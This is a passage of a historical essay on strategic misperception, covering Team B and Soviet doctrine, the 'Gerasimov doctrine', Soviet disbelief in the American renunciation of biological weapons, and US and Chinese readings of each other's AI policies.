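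A censor can stop an officer from publishing what the Party forbids, but that does not make every published officer a spokesman for the Party. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff describes what American analysts found in 1961, when Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, supplied secret editions of the General Staff's journal, *Military Thought*. Some officers writing in it expected a long ground war and others a short nuclear one. Official doctrine combined the two views, and the regime had deliberately encouraged the argument. Pipes later drew on the same journal for evidence of a settled Soviet strategy.

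The second step treats writing about how to fight as evidence of what leaders believe about the outcome, which easily leads to treating it as evidence that they want to fight. Officers have to plan for the failure of deterrence whether or not they expect to survive it. Pipes recalled Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, saying that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved impeachment. A Soviet historian who used Pipes's method could have concluded that Washington thought it could fight and win. *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, an essay in the CIA's files, also points out that the Soviet Union sought the ability to survive and win a war partly to help prevent one.

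Pipes distinguished seeking superiority from planning an attack, and complained that his critics confused the two. But Team B went beyond what the doctrinal texts supported when it predicted that superiority would lead Moscow into a "dramatically more aggressive" pursuit of hegemony.

### The testimony of Soviet officers and planners

Around the end of the Cold War, John Hines and colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers, weapons designers and Party officials about the years from 1965 to 1985. Hines compared their answers with American interpretations from those years. Burr and Savranskaya published the BDM study with a summary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

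The interviews contradict Pipes's central claim. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and in 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. The official position was that the country could survive a nuclear war, but according to the interviews nobody in the leadership believed it. Team B had cited a 1969 Soviet civil defence manual claiming that preparation could limit losses to 5–8 per cent of the urban population. During a 1972 exercise, however, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 per cent of industry. A general who was there remembered that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to push a button, and asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

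The testimony supports Team B on other points. The Soviet Union did seek nuclear superiority, especially in intercontinental missiles. Until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, Soviet leaders also kept the option of a pre-emptive strike, an attack on an enemy they believed was about to launch. Team B had written that Moscow thought it must be ready to strike first if war appeared imminent. The BDM analysts criticized American officials for playing down this danger.

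But the Soviet motives look different from those Team B inferred. Soviet planners wanted more missiles because they thought the United States was trying to stay ahead, and virtually all the interviewees said they had believed it was preparing a first strike. Some based this on satellite photographs showing that American missile silos were lightly protected and close together, reasoning that such vulnerable missiles must be meant for a first strike. Each country was inferring aggressive plans from the other's hardware.

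Part of the Soviet build-up may have resulted from industrial pressure and weak leadership rather than strategy. Interviewees described a weak leadership under the ailing Brezhnev and a defence industry that delivered more weapons than the armed forces requested. Design bureaus built different missiles for the same mission, and industry officials resisted cuts because of the unemployment they would cause. Team B had criticized the CIA for looking at each weapons programme separately and missing their common purpose. If the interviewees were right, the programmes often had less common purpose than Team B thought, and its reading would be a clear case of the perception of centralization.

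This evidence is limited because memories fade, and retired officers had reason to present themselves as peaceful and to blame industrialists. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded about the industry's role. But the interviewees also admitted to seeking superiority and preparing for pre-emption, which they might have left out if they were intent on improving their image. The former American officials BDM interviewed generally agreed that Moscow had not thought a nuclear war could be won.

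### Which of Team B's claims held up

Team B was right that earlier estimates of future Soviet missile numbers had been far too low. Garthoff reports that in 1964 the agencies predicted between 400 and 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. He attributes similar later errors to the assumption that Moscow wanted only a satisfactory deterrent, which is close to Team B's diagnosis. But the team's history of the estimates began in 1962, so it left out the "missile gap" years just before, when the agencies had overestimated Soviet missile numbers. In December 1957 they predicted up to 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had four by then.

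Team B's own forecasts did worse. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had fewer than half that number, according to Anne Cahn, a former arms control official and critic of the exercise, in *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*. The team also found no new Soviet system for detecting American missile submarines, although Moscow had spent heavily on research. It called this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Garthoff had documented the earlier undercounts, but he judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong and that its corrections consistently made the threat look larger.

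Pipes replied that such critics attacked the team's motives and ignored its findings. He had a point about the official inquiry. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) credited Team B with some valid criticisms and faulted it for representing one segment of opinion, but did not try to judge whose estimates were correct. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the one-sided membership, arguing that testing a consensus requires people who doubt it.

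Pipes also weakened his case in replying to Howard Stoertz, who had been in charge of the CIA's 1976 estimate. Stoertz wrote to *Commentary* that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the claim that Moscow thought it could win. Pipes answered that boasts about winning had become rarer in Soviet military literature largely because the publicity around Team B had shown Soviet leaders how much such boasts hurt the country's image abroad. But if Moscow could adjust its military journals to suit foreign readers, those journals were not the reliable record of internal thinking that his method required.

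The two men also disagreed about what Team B had changed. Pipes wrote that the CIA revised its 1976 estimate drastically after a meeting at which senior members of Team B overwhelmed a group of junior analysts. Stoertz replied that the estimates had been growing more pessimistic for several years because of the Soviet build-up. Pipes also credited the team with preparing opinion for Reagan's rearmament, and Cahn asked whether it contributed to that rearmament. Team B's ideas did reach people in power, since Reagan gave posts to nearly thirty members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that shared Team B's outlook. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and continuing missile deployments would have strengthened the case for more military spending anyway.

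### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

Team B at least had a large body of Soviet writing to work from, but the "Gerasimov doctrine" grew out of a single article. "The Value of Science Is in the Foresight" appeared in the Russian newspaper *Military-Industrial Courier* in February 2013. It was a speech that Valery Gerasimov, who had recently become chief of Russia's General Staff, had given to military scholars.

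Gerasimov was largely describing what he believed the West was doing. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, says he was discussing what he saw as American activity in Libya and the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in 2010. He wanted the scholars to help the armed forces understand this way of fighting because Russia might be its next target. His account was doubtful. NATO had bombed Libya, but the uprisings he attributed to an American plan had mostly local causes.

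The article attracted far more attention in the West after Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. That year Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, discussed it in a blog post, *The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War*. According to Riddle's *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine*, he meant the name as a clever label and did not intend readers to take it literally, but many did. Riddle describes a belief in the Western press and among some Russia watchers that Gerasimov had published a blueprint for Ukraine and for war with the West. Romeo Squared (2018), a personal website, summarized the supposed doctrine as a call to undermine an opponent's society through disinformation, subversion, limited force and attacks on democratic institutions.

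Russia's use of disinformation and unacknowledged troops in Ukraine gave Western governments good reason to worry about its conduct. A general who studies a rival's methods may well want to copy them, but Gerasimov's article added little to the evidence from that conduct. He had published it a year before a revolt in Kyiv toppled Ukraine's president and gave Moscow both a motive and an opportunity to act.

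In March 2018 Galeotti apologized in *Foreign Policy* for the label. The doctrine "doesn't exist", Galeotti (2018) wrote, and pretending otherwise kept people from understanding the "real, but different" challenge that Russia posed. In a journal article the same year, which Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018) quotes, he explained that the label suggested a concrete plan and a disciplined state to carry it out. He thought Russia was closer to an "adhocracy" of feuding individuals and interests. A government that expects a single plan will look for orders from the General Staff and may miss businessmen, spies and officials who are improvising.

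It is harder to show that the label changed any government's decisions. The Internet Governance Project argues that the label helped turn American social media into a national security issue, but Russian interference in the 2016 American election would probably have done that anyway. Not everyone welcomed the retraction. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) listed it among several "strange turns" in the Western debate.

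Gerasimov's views were still worth studying. *Was bleibt von der „Gerasimov-Doktrin“?*, a chapter in an Austrian defence ministry book on the myth, quotes research showing that the Russian military influences foreign policy by shaping how the elite sees threats. His article is good evidence that Russia's top general feared Western-backed uprisings. Russia's official Military Doctrine, which is public and approved by the president, was a better source on national strategy.

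## Soviet disbelief in the American renunciation of biological weapons

Team B dismissed private Soviet reassurances about nuclear war as deception. A few years earlier, Soviet officials had viewed an American promise in much the same way, even though the United States backed it by destroying weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or the toxins they produce to harm people, animals or crops. The country would limit its biological research to defensive work such as vaccines.

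Nixon's reasons for renouncing biological weapons were mainly military and domestic, and none depended on the Soviet Union doing anything in return. By the late 1960s, scientists at the American programme's centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, were studying 22 microorganisms. But *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) reports that American officials had never stopped doubting the military value of such weapons, and that a panel appointed by Nixon recommended ending the programme. Public anger over chemical and biological arms had also merged with the protests against the Vietnam War, and pickets stood outside Fort Detrick every day. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent another argument to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. According to The New York Review of Books, he warned that American research would pioneer a technology that other states could copy.

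The army destroyed its biological stockpile while American and foreign journalists watched. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, and most of Fort Detrick's buildings went to the National Cancer Institute. A small army unit stayed there to work on defences against biological attack.

Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, banned developing, producing or keeping the weapons but gave countries no reliable way to check on one another.

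### The secret Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, months before the country signed the treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a major expansion. The new programme would use genetic engineering, then a new field, to make germs that were deadlier, survived antibiotics or escaped detection.

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that reported to a directorate of the Soviet military. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities across the whole programme. At least seven or eight of these were plants that could together start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed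 on contaminated meat.

The programme's managers also hid its purpose from most of their own staff. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 employees had the clearance needed to know that the work was offensive, according to Leitenberg's slides for a book presentation (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2013). When the treaty came into force, *Pravda* reported the news but did not print the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require the destruction of existing ones.

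### What Soviet officials believed

Ken Alibek, a military doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy head in 1988 and moved to the United States in 1992, is the best-known witness to Soviet disbelief. "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," he wrote. He and his colleagues thought the Americans had only hidden their work more carefully and were using the growing defensive unit at Fort Detrick as a cover.

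Soviet suspicions also drew on American press reports and congressional hearings, which showed that some prominent Americans suspected a secret programme too. Some American experts alleged that the CIA, which had run its own unit at Fort Detrick since 1952, was still developing biological agents. The CIA denied it, but Alibek and his colleagues gave little weight to a denial from an intelligence agency. They read too much into this domestic debate, because Americans' distrust of their own government was not proof that it was cheating.

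Alibek was about nineteen in 1969 and joined the programme in the mid-1970s, so he can't testify to the first Soviet reaction. A visit in August 1972 provides better evidence. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four through former weapons buildings in the United States. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a report in *Science* that Petrovsky complained about the visit's "superficiality". The reporter, Nicholas Wade, guessed that the visitors still suspected secret research. But Petrovsky's complaint may not have been sincere, since he made it at a press conference, months after the Central Committee had approved the expansion of the Soviet programme.

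Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg published a long history of the Soviet programme in 2012, based partly on interviews with its former scientists. Those who had worked in the secret laboratories said they all had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to Leitenberg's slides, the officers never presented evidence. Some scientists found the briefings crude. This testimony is good evidence of what the KGB told the scientists, but it doesn't show whether senior officials believed the claim.

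Soviet officers may also have misunderstood what they read in American military journals. In 1970 a US Army staff college journal led with "Ethnic Weapons", an article about agents that would harm only populations without a natural defence against them. Zilinskas thinks the article must have reached General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme, but cites no document showing that it did. An article like that in a Soviet military journal would almost always have signalled official approval, and Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers assumed the same of an American one. Pipes later read Soviet journals in much the same way, though he had more reason to, because a censor had checked them.

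### The American disinformation operation

The United States itself supplied Soviet intelligence with false evidence of a secret programme. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Moscow about American chemical and biological research. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* describes one of them, an army sergeant named Cassidy, whom the FBI had arranged for a Soviet naval attaché to meet in 1959. Another was Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, who secretly worked for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army added the false claim that the United States still had a covert offensive biological programme.

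Leitenberg says that nobody else in the government supervised this effort or knew about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971, after the FBI briefed State Department officials, and the messages ended by the middle of that year. It is unclear from Leitenberg's slides whether the FBI and the army sent Moscow a final message or just stopped. If they just stopped, Soviet intelligence had no obvious reason to discard what it had already received.

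Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, raised the possibility that American intelligence's false reports had backfired. The timing fits, since the reports arrived in the two years before the Central Committee approved the expansion. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake". *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists) says they thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes the book's more specific suggestion that the operation may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

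By 2014 Leitenberg had reached a firmer and nearly opposite conclusion. He told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee documents available to him never mention it, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of it. Soviet intelligence also never identified a site in the United States for the supposed work.

His case has gaps. The documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are a poor guide to what persuaded Soviet leaders in 1971. Most of the scientists had no access to high-level decisions and would not have known what a GRU source had reported. His interviews with former Politburo staff are stronger evidence, but they took place decades after the event. The false reports may have helped the programme's supporters, but nobody has shown that the reports reached the people who made the decision.

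The Soviet government had reacted to American biological weapons before Nixon renounced them. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff on a secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed evidence of a large American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations. Garthoff could not obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in an archive index. The American biological programme was real in 1967, so when Nixon announced its end in 1969, Soviet officials had years of accurate intelligence that it existed. They interpreted the announcement to fit what they already believed, as Jervis's work would predict.

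### Who wanted the programme

Some Soviet scientists and officers had reasons to want the programme whatever the Americans did. The most important was probably Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum saying that national defence required biological weapons made with new techniques. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected. He had not read the memorandum but had heard what it contained from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

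Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. Still, nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win over the leadership, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons.

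In the late 1960s Smirnov faced colleagues in the Defence Ministry who thought biological weapons were ineffective and, given the growing nuclear arsenal, unnecessary. Nixon's decision may have helped them, because the Americans had apparently come to the same conclusion. Zilinskas believes Smirnov answered that Washington had lied and moved the work to companies and universities. The records are closed, so this is conjecture. If he did say this, it would have turned Nixon's decision from a good argument for closing the Soviet programme into a good argument for enlarging it. The GRU, which habitually exaggerated American military strength to the General Staff, could help him.

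A more cynical explanation is that Soviet leaders knew the Americans had stopped and saw a chance to get ahead. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues that they used the treaty to seek a monopoly on biological weapons. Alibek eventually came to a similar view. He reasoned that the most senior officials must have known the truth, because their capable intelligence agencies had found no real evidence of an American programme. He thought they kept telling scientists that one existed to give them a sense of urgency. This explanation is plausible for the 1980s but weaker for 1971, when the double agents' reports would have looked like real evidence to anyone who trusted them.

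The Soviet weapons do not look like an answer to a secret American programme. A hidden arsenal cannot deter an attack, though the Soviet Union could hardly have admitted to one after signing the treaty. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, and many of the scientists said that the target was China. Alibek, however, describes a 1988 meeting at which he and three colonels worked out how to load anthrax onto SS-18 missiles for use against American and European cities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say that nobody completed such a system.

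Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would probably have pressed for a larger programme even if they had trusted Nixon. Disbelief in Nixon's promise made their case easier to win and helped keep thousands of scientists at work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas still consider the leadership's motives unresolved.

### Restraint that a rival cannot check

Nixon's renunciation required the United States to give up a stockpile and a production plant. But it was weak evidence of sincerity, because a government that planned to cheat could also have burned its old stocks, invited journalists to watch and moved the research to a vaccine laboratory.

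Suppose a Soviet analyst thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the Americans were sincere. A sincere government would certainly have closed its weapons plant, but he might have thought a deceitful one would do so 80 per cent of the time. The closure should then have raised his estimate only to about 35 per cent. If inspectors had next visited any site they chose, and a cheat had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, a clean result would have raised it to about 84 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a sincere step can look almost the same as a ruse, which is also how some Chinese observers see American calls to slow AI.

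Soviet officials had a particular reason to suspect a ruse, because they were carrying one out themselves. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the army unit at Fort Detrick hid its real purpose "like Biopreparat". They knew from their own work that a weapons programme could pass for medical research.

The lack of verification also helped the Soviet Union hide its cheating. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was poor throughout the 1970s, and the full scale of the violation became clear only after Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in Moscow in May 1990, according to Soviet notes published by the National Security Archive. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

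In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected former American weapons sites. He found dusty floors and rusted doors, and at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the army had once filled bomblets with germs, he met biologists grafting skin onto mice for transplant research. He became convinced that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme, but the Defence Ministry's representatives were still suspicious. One colonel stopped the bus to climb a water tower and inspect it.

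Before the trip, Biopreparat's head, General Yuri Kalinin, had told Alibek to come back with evidence of American weapons regardless of what he saw. The delegation's ten-page report contained no such evidence. Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that the visit had proved the American programme still existed, and sent both to the Kremlin. The military directorate in charge of the Soviet programme added a recommendation to continue offensive research.

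## The American AI reports of 2016 and China's AI plan of 2017

In late 2016, Chinese officials could read about what the United States intended to do about AI in three reports on the White House website. China published its own national AI plan in July 2017, and Americans were soon reading it in translation. Many readers in both countries took the other side's documents for the programme of a government that had clear goals and was organized to achieve them.

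### Three reports without a budget

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the report's 23 recommendations were mild, such as encouraging institutions to examine how they could use AI responsibly. Alongside it the council issued a strategic plan for AI research that set seven priorities for federal funding, including long-term basic research, safety, shared datasets and collaboration between people and machines. In December President Barack Obama's economic and science advisers added a third report, mainly about jobs.

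These reports had no legal force and came with no money, and the research plan left agencies to set their own programmes. Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) called it extraordinary that all three expected machine learning to transform both the economy and national security, but this forecast committed the United States to very little.

Obama left office a month after the third report, and the Trump administration at first showed little interest in AI. In March 2017 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI taking people's jobs was "not even on our radar screen". The White House science office had no director until January 2019. The administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the academic research the reports recommended expanding. It did reissue the research plan in June 2019, adding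 partnerships with industry as an eighth priority. But in the first half of 2017, while Chinese officials were drafting their plan, hardly any senior American officials were promoting the American one.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese reading

Jamestown Foundation's *Technological Entanglement?* attributes AI's rise to the top of Beijing's agenda to the victory of the computer program AlphaGo and to concern about the American AI agenda that seemed to be emerging in late 2016. Google's DeepMind laboratory in London had built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game invented in China. In March 2016 the program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* puts the match's audience at more than 280 million, most of them Chinese, and quotes the technologist Kai-Fu Lee's remark that the match "lit a fire under the Chinese technology community".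 In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, China's best player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. China published its national AI plan two months later.

People often call AlphaGo's victory China's "Sputnik moment", after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Sputnik led to lasting American investment in science, but exaggerated American estimates of a "missile gap" soon followed. AlphaGo was a company's research project and had nothing to do with the White House reports, but a reader in Beijing could easily have seen them as a single American push.

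The evidence that Chinese officials read the reports as a national strategy is mostly indirect. The Chinese plan resembles them in calling for long-term basic research, better training, technical standards, work on safety and closer cooperation between people and machines. But this resemblance is weak evidence that the reports alarmed Chinese officials, because a ministry drafting an AI policy in 2017 would have looked for the best recent government work whatever it thought of Washington's intentions. Chinese scientists who wanted money also had a reason to stress American progress, much as Ovchinnikov had a reason to stress national defence in 1970. One of them, Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, was already promoting a national programme that he called AI 2.0.

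China had started planning for AI before the American reports appeared. Wilson Center (2017) lists an April 2016 robotics plan from three central agencies and a three-year AI plan under the "Internet Plus" programme. The Jamestown Foundation dates the three-year plan to May 2016 and says it aimed to create an industry worth billions of yuan by 2018. In August 2016 China launched fifteen major science programmes, which covered big data, intelligent manufacturing and robotics. AlphaGo and the American reports probably helped to turn this scattered activity into a single national priority.

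### The New Generation AI Development Plan

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan has three stages. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030 it was to reach a world-leading level overall and become, in a common English translation, the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and because Chinese has no articles, the phrase could refer to one leading centre among several. The aim of reaching a world-leading level is clear in either translation.

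The plan also called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030, with far higher targets for related industries. English summaries sometimes failed to distinguish the core industry from related ones. The Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) described an industry worth nearly $150 billion "in the next few years", which fits the 2020 targets only if they include related industries.

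Unlike the White House reports, the plan set out the leadership's priorities for officials whose careers depended on the Party. But it provided no funding itself, and other bodies had to turn it into projects. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to lead national AI platforms: Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Baidu had been working on driverless cars for years, so the ministry was partly endorsing what companies were already doing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its own three-year action plan in December.

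Local governments competed to show enthusiasm for AI. In May 2018 the city of Tianjin announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, about $16 billion. Local officials wanted to attract companies and please Beijing, and announcing a large fund helped with both, whether or not the city spent the money. Foreign analysts who added up such announcements could get a large total for national AI spending, but the announcements didn't show how much had actually been spent.

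Beijing's priorities also kept changing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three periods: one up to 2022 when the Party reasserted control over technology companies, a looser one when it wanted economic growth, and another that began in early 2025 after a breakthrough by the AI company DeepSeek. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and was not among the companies the ministry had chosen in 2017. An analyst who treated the plan as a timetable would not have expected the crackdown on technology companies or DeepSeek's breakthrough.

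### How Americans presented the plan

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, spoke about the plan at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be better than the Americans by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He added that the Chinese government had said so.

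Schmidt had the dates right, but he turned the plan's targets into predictions and overstated two of them. He said China would be better than the United States by 2025, when the plan called for it to lead only in some areas. He also predicted dominance by 2030, though the plan's "world-leading level" need not mean that. He was speaking to Americans, and wanted Washington to adopt its own AI strategy and let in more foreign researchers, but Chinese analysts could read his speech as a sign that the American elite had decided on a race.

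Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources, and progress" should concern all Americans. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Those ties would have benefited the industry Schmidt came from, although that does not make the warning wrong.

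In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The commission's ideas evidently reached policymakers. The 2017 plan's own contribution is less clear, because American officials were also worried about Chinese military modernization.

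Schmidt sometimes presented the matter as unsettled. In a foreword to Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), he wrote that such dilemmas needed deeper analysis from a broader range of independent voices.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, objects in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* to Western observers treating the plan as proof that China leads in AI. The plan's first stage was to catch up by 2020, which suggests that the government believed China was behind. The plan was good evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted, because the country's cabinet had issued it, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese laboratories could do or how closely ministries and companies would follow it.

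Some American analysts had expected tight coordination before the plan was released. In June 2017 the Wilson Center wrote that because China's government was centralized, the State Council might streamline individual ministries' guidance. The national plan partly confirmed this a month later. But the Wilson Center also noted that state-owned companies might influence AI adoption in the sectors they dominated. Writers who presented the plan as a blueprint tended to leave out that kind of bargaining.

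### Ding's misperception spiral

In December 2024, Ding titled issue 292 of *ChinAI Newsletter* "The Misperception Spiral in US-China tech policy competition". The issue features "Chinese Misperceptions of U.S. Technology Strategy". Ding contends that Chinese thinkers misunderstand American technology strategy, and he presents their error in the title as part of an interaction between the two countries. In this version of the spiral model, one government mistakes the other's scattered policies for a coordinated campaign and responds with a national programme, which the other then takes as proof of a campaign against itself.

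Ding points to a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that the Defense Department's lists of critical technologies rarely informed export controls or other policy decisions, though the lists were meant to guide officials. A foreign analyst could reasonably mistake such a list for the core of a plan to keep technology from rivals.

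Other evidence supports the claim that Chinese observers see more unity in American policy than there is. Segal (2019) found a widespread consensus among Chinese policymakers and analysts that Washington was pursuing containment. They held this view even though Trump's tweets, personnel changes and unusual policymaking had left Beijing unsure of his ultimate aims. Zhou Wen, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that America's "real intention" was to suppress China's high-tech industries. This is close to what Jervis described, since observers saw the confusion and still found a steady purpose behind it.

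The consensus had some basis. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its American suppliers and nearly destroyed it. Within weeks Trump was trying to rescue the company, and the department soon lifted the ban. The episode showed that the United States could cripple a Chinese company, but also that the president and the Commerce Department had no common plan. In May 2019 the department restricted sales to Huawei, a much larger Chinese company, and after the chip controls of October 2022, "containment" described American policy better than it had in 2017. Part of the Chinese reading may have come true because both governments acted on their fears.

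People who firmly believe in a coordinated campaign can also explain away evidence against it. In August 2026 a scholar interviewed by Fudan University said that Trump's decision to rescind some of Biden's AI orders in no sense meant that technology competition was easing. The scholar thought the United States was shifting from restricting China's access to technology towards contesting control of the world's AI systems, and could cite an official American plan to export such systems. This interpretation may be correct, but an observer who treats both new restrictions and the repeal of old orders as parts of the same campaign needs to say what would count as evidence against that view.

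Not every Chinese writer sees a state strategy. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* presents a 2025 editorial from the *Beijing Cultural Review*, an influential platform for liberal intellectuals. Its editors blamed Silicon Valley investors such as Peter Thiel. In their view, these investors talk up rivalry with China to protect their own interests, and have pushed for export controls abroad and deregulation at home. Ding thought some of the comparisons were too crude, but the editors had noticed that American companies have their own interests, which the containment theory tends to leave out.

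CSET found that Chinese experts also tend to overestimate American military AI capabilities compared with what open sources report. This could intensify competition even if Beijing understood American intentions perfectly, because a government that thinks its rival is further ahead has more reason to hurry.

All of this comes from scholars, who do not make policy. In *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals*, Li (2026) describes think tanks, university centres and commentators responding to the strategy within hours in December 2025, and cautions against treating their views as Beijing's. An American who presents one Fudan professor's view as China's position makes the same mistake that Ding finds in Chinese writing about the United States.

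Events from 2016 to 2022 fit the pattern of a spiral, but the cause of each step is uncertain. American progress helped to prompt the Chinese plan, Schmidt and his commission drew some of their best material from that plan, and the commission supported controls that Chinese analysts now cite as proof of containment. Yet China's drive for technological self-reliance goes back at least to its "Made in China 2025" programme of 2015, before the White House reports or AlphaGo's victory over Lee. Both governments would probably have competed over AI even if they had read each other well. Misreading more likely affected how fast and how broadly they competed.

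### Military-civil fusion

The 2017 plan includes a section on military-civil fusion, a broader Chinese policy of linking civilian and defence industry. The Atlantic Council quotes a description of the policy as a "seamless flow" of technology, knowledge, talent and money between the two. China's leader, Xi Jinping, made the policy a national strategy and set up a central commission to oversee it.

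In January 2020 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, told technology executives in Silicon Valley that Chinese law required companies and researchers to share technology with the military. If this were literally true, every sale to a Chinese company, or joint project with one, would amount to a transfer to the Chinese military. *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, an article by Farrow, a US Air Force captain, similarly assumes that military-civil fusion lets Beijing turn civilian investment to military uses rapidly and efficiently.

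Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai examined such claims in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). They found no legal duty for companies to take part in fusion. They accepted that the party-state does not need a law to make a company hand over technology, but wrote that the policy seems to rely more on incentives than on coercion. The policy also needs years of willing cooperation between engineers and soldiers, which is harder to obtain by order than a blueprint.

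Private technology companies often had little incentive to work for the military. Most could earn more from commercial customers, and those that wanted military work had to deal with licensing and secrecy rules. State-owned defence conglomerates guarded their monopolies, and Xi appeared to have largely given up on reforming them. Kania and Laskai concluded that only a limited proportion of high-tech companies openly worked for the military, although they thought the number might grow. Chinese leaders had been trying to bring the civilian and defence economies together since the early 1980s, under Deng Xiaoping, with poor results.

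Spending on military-civil fusion was harder to judge. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 investment funds for it since 2015, with a planned total of over $68.5 billion. Some funds apparently did not spend all they had raised, and some may have overstated how much they had. It was also unclear how much of the money went back to the state-owned companies the policy was supposed to work around.

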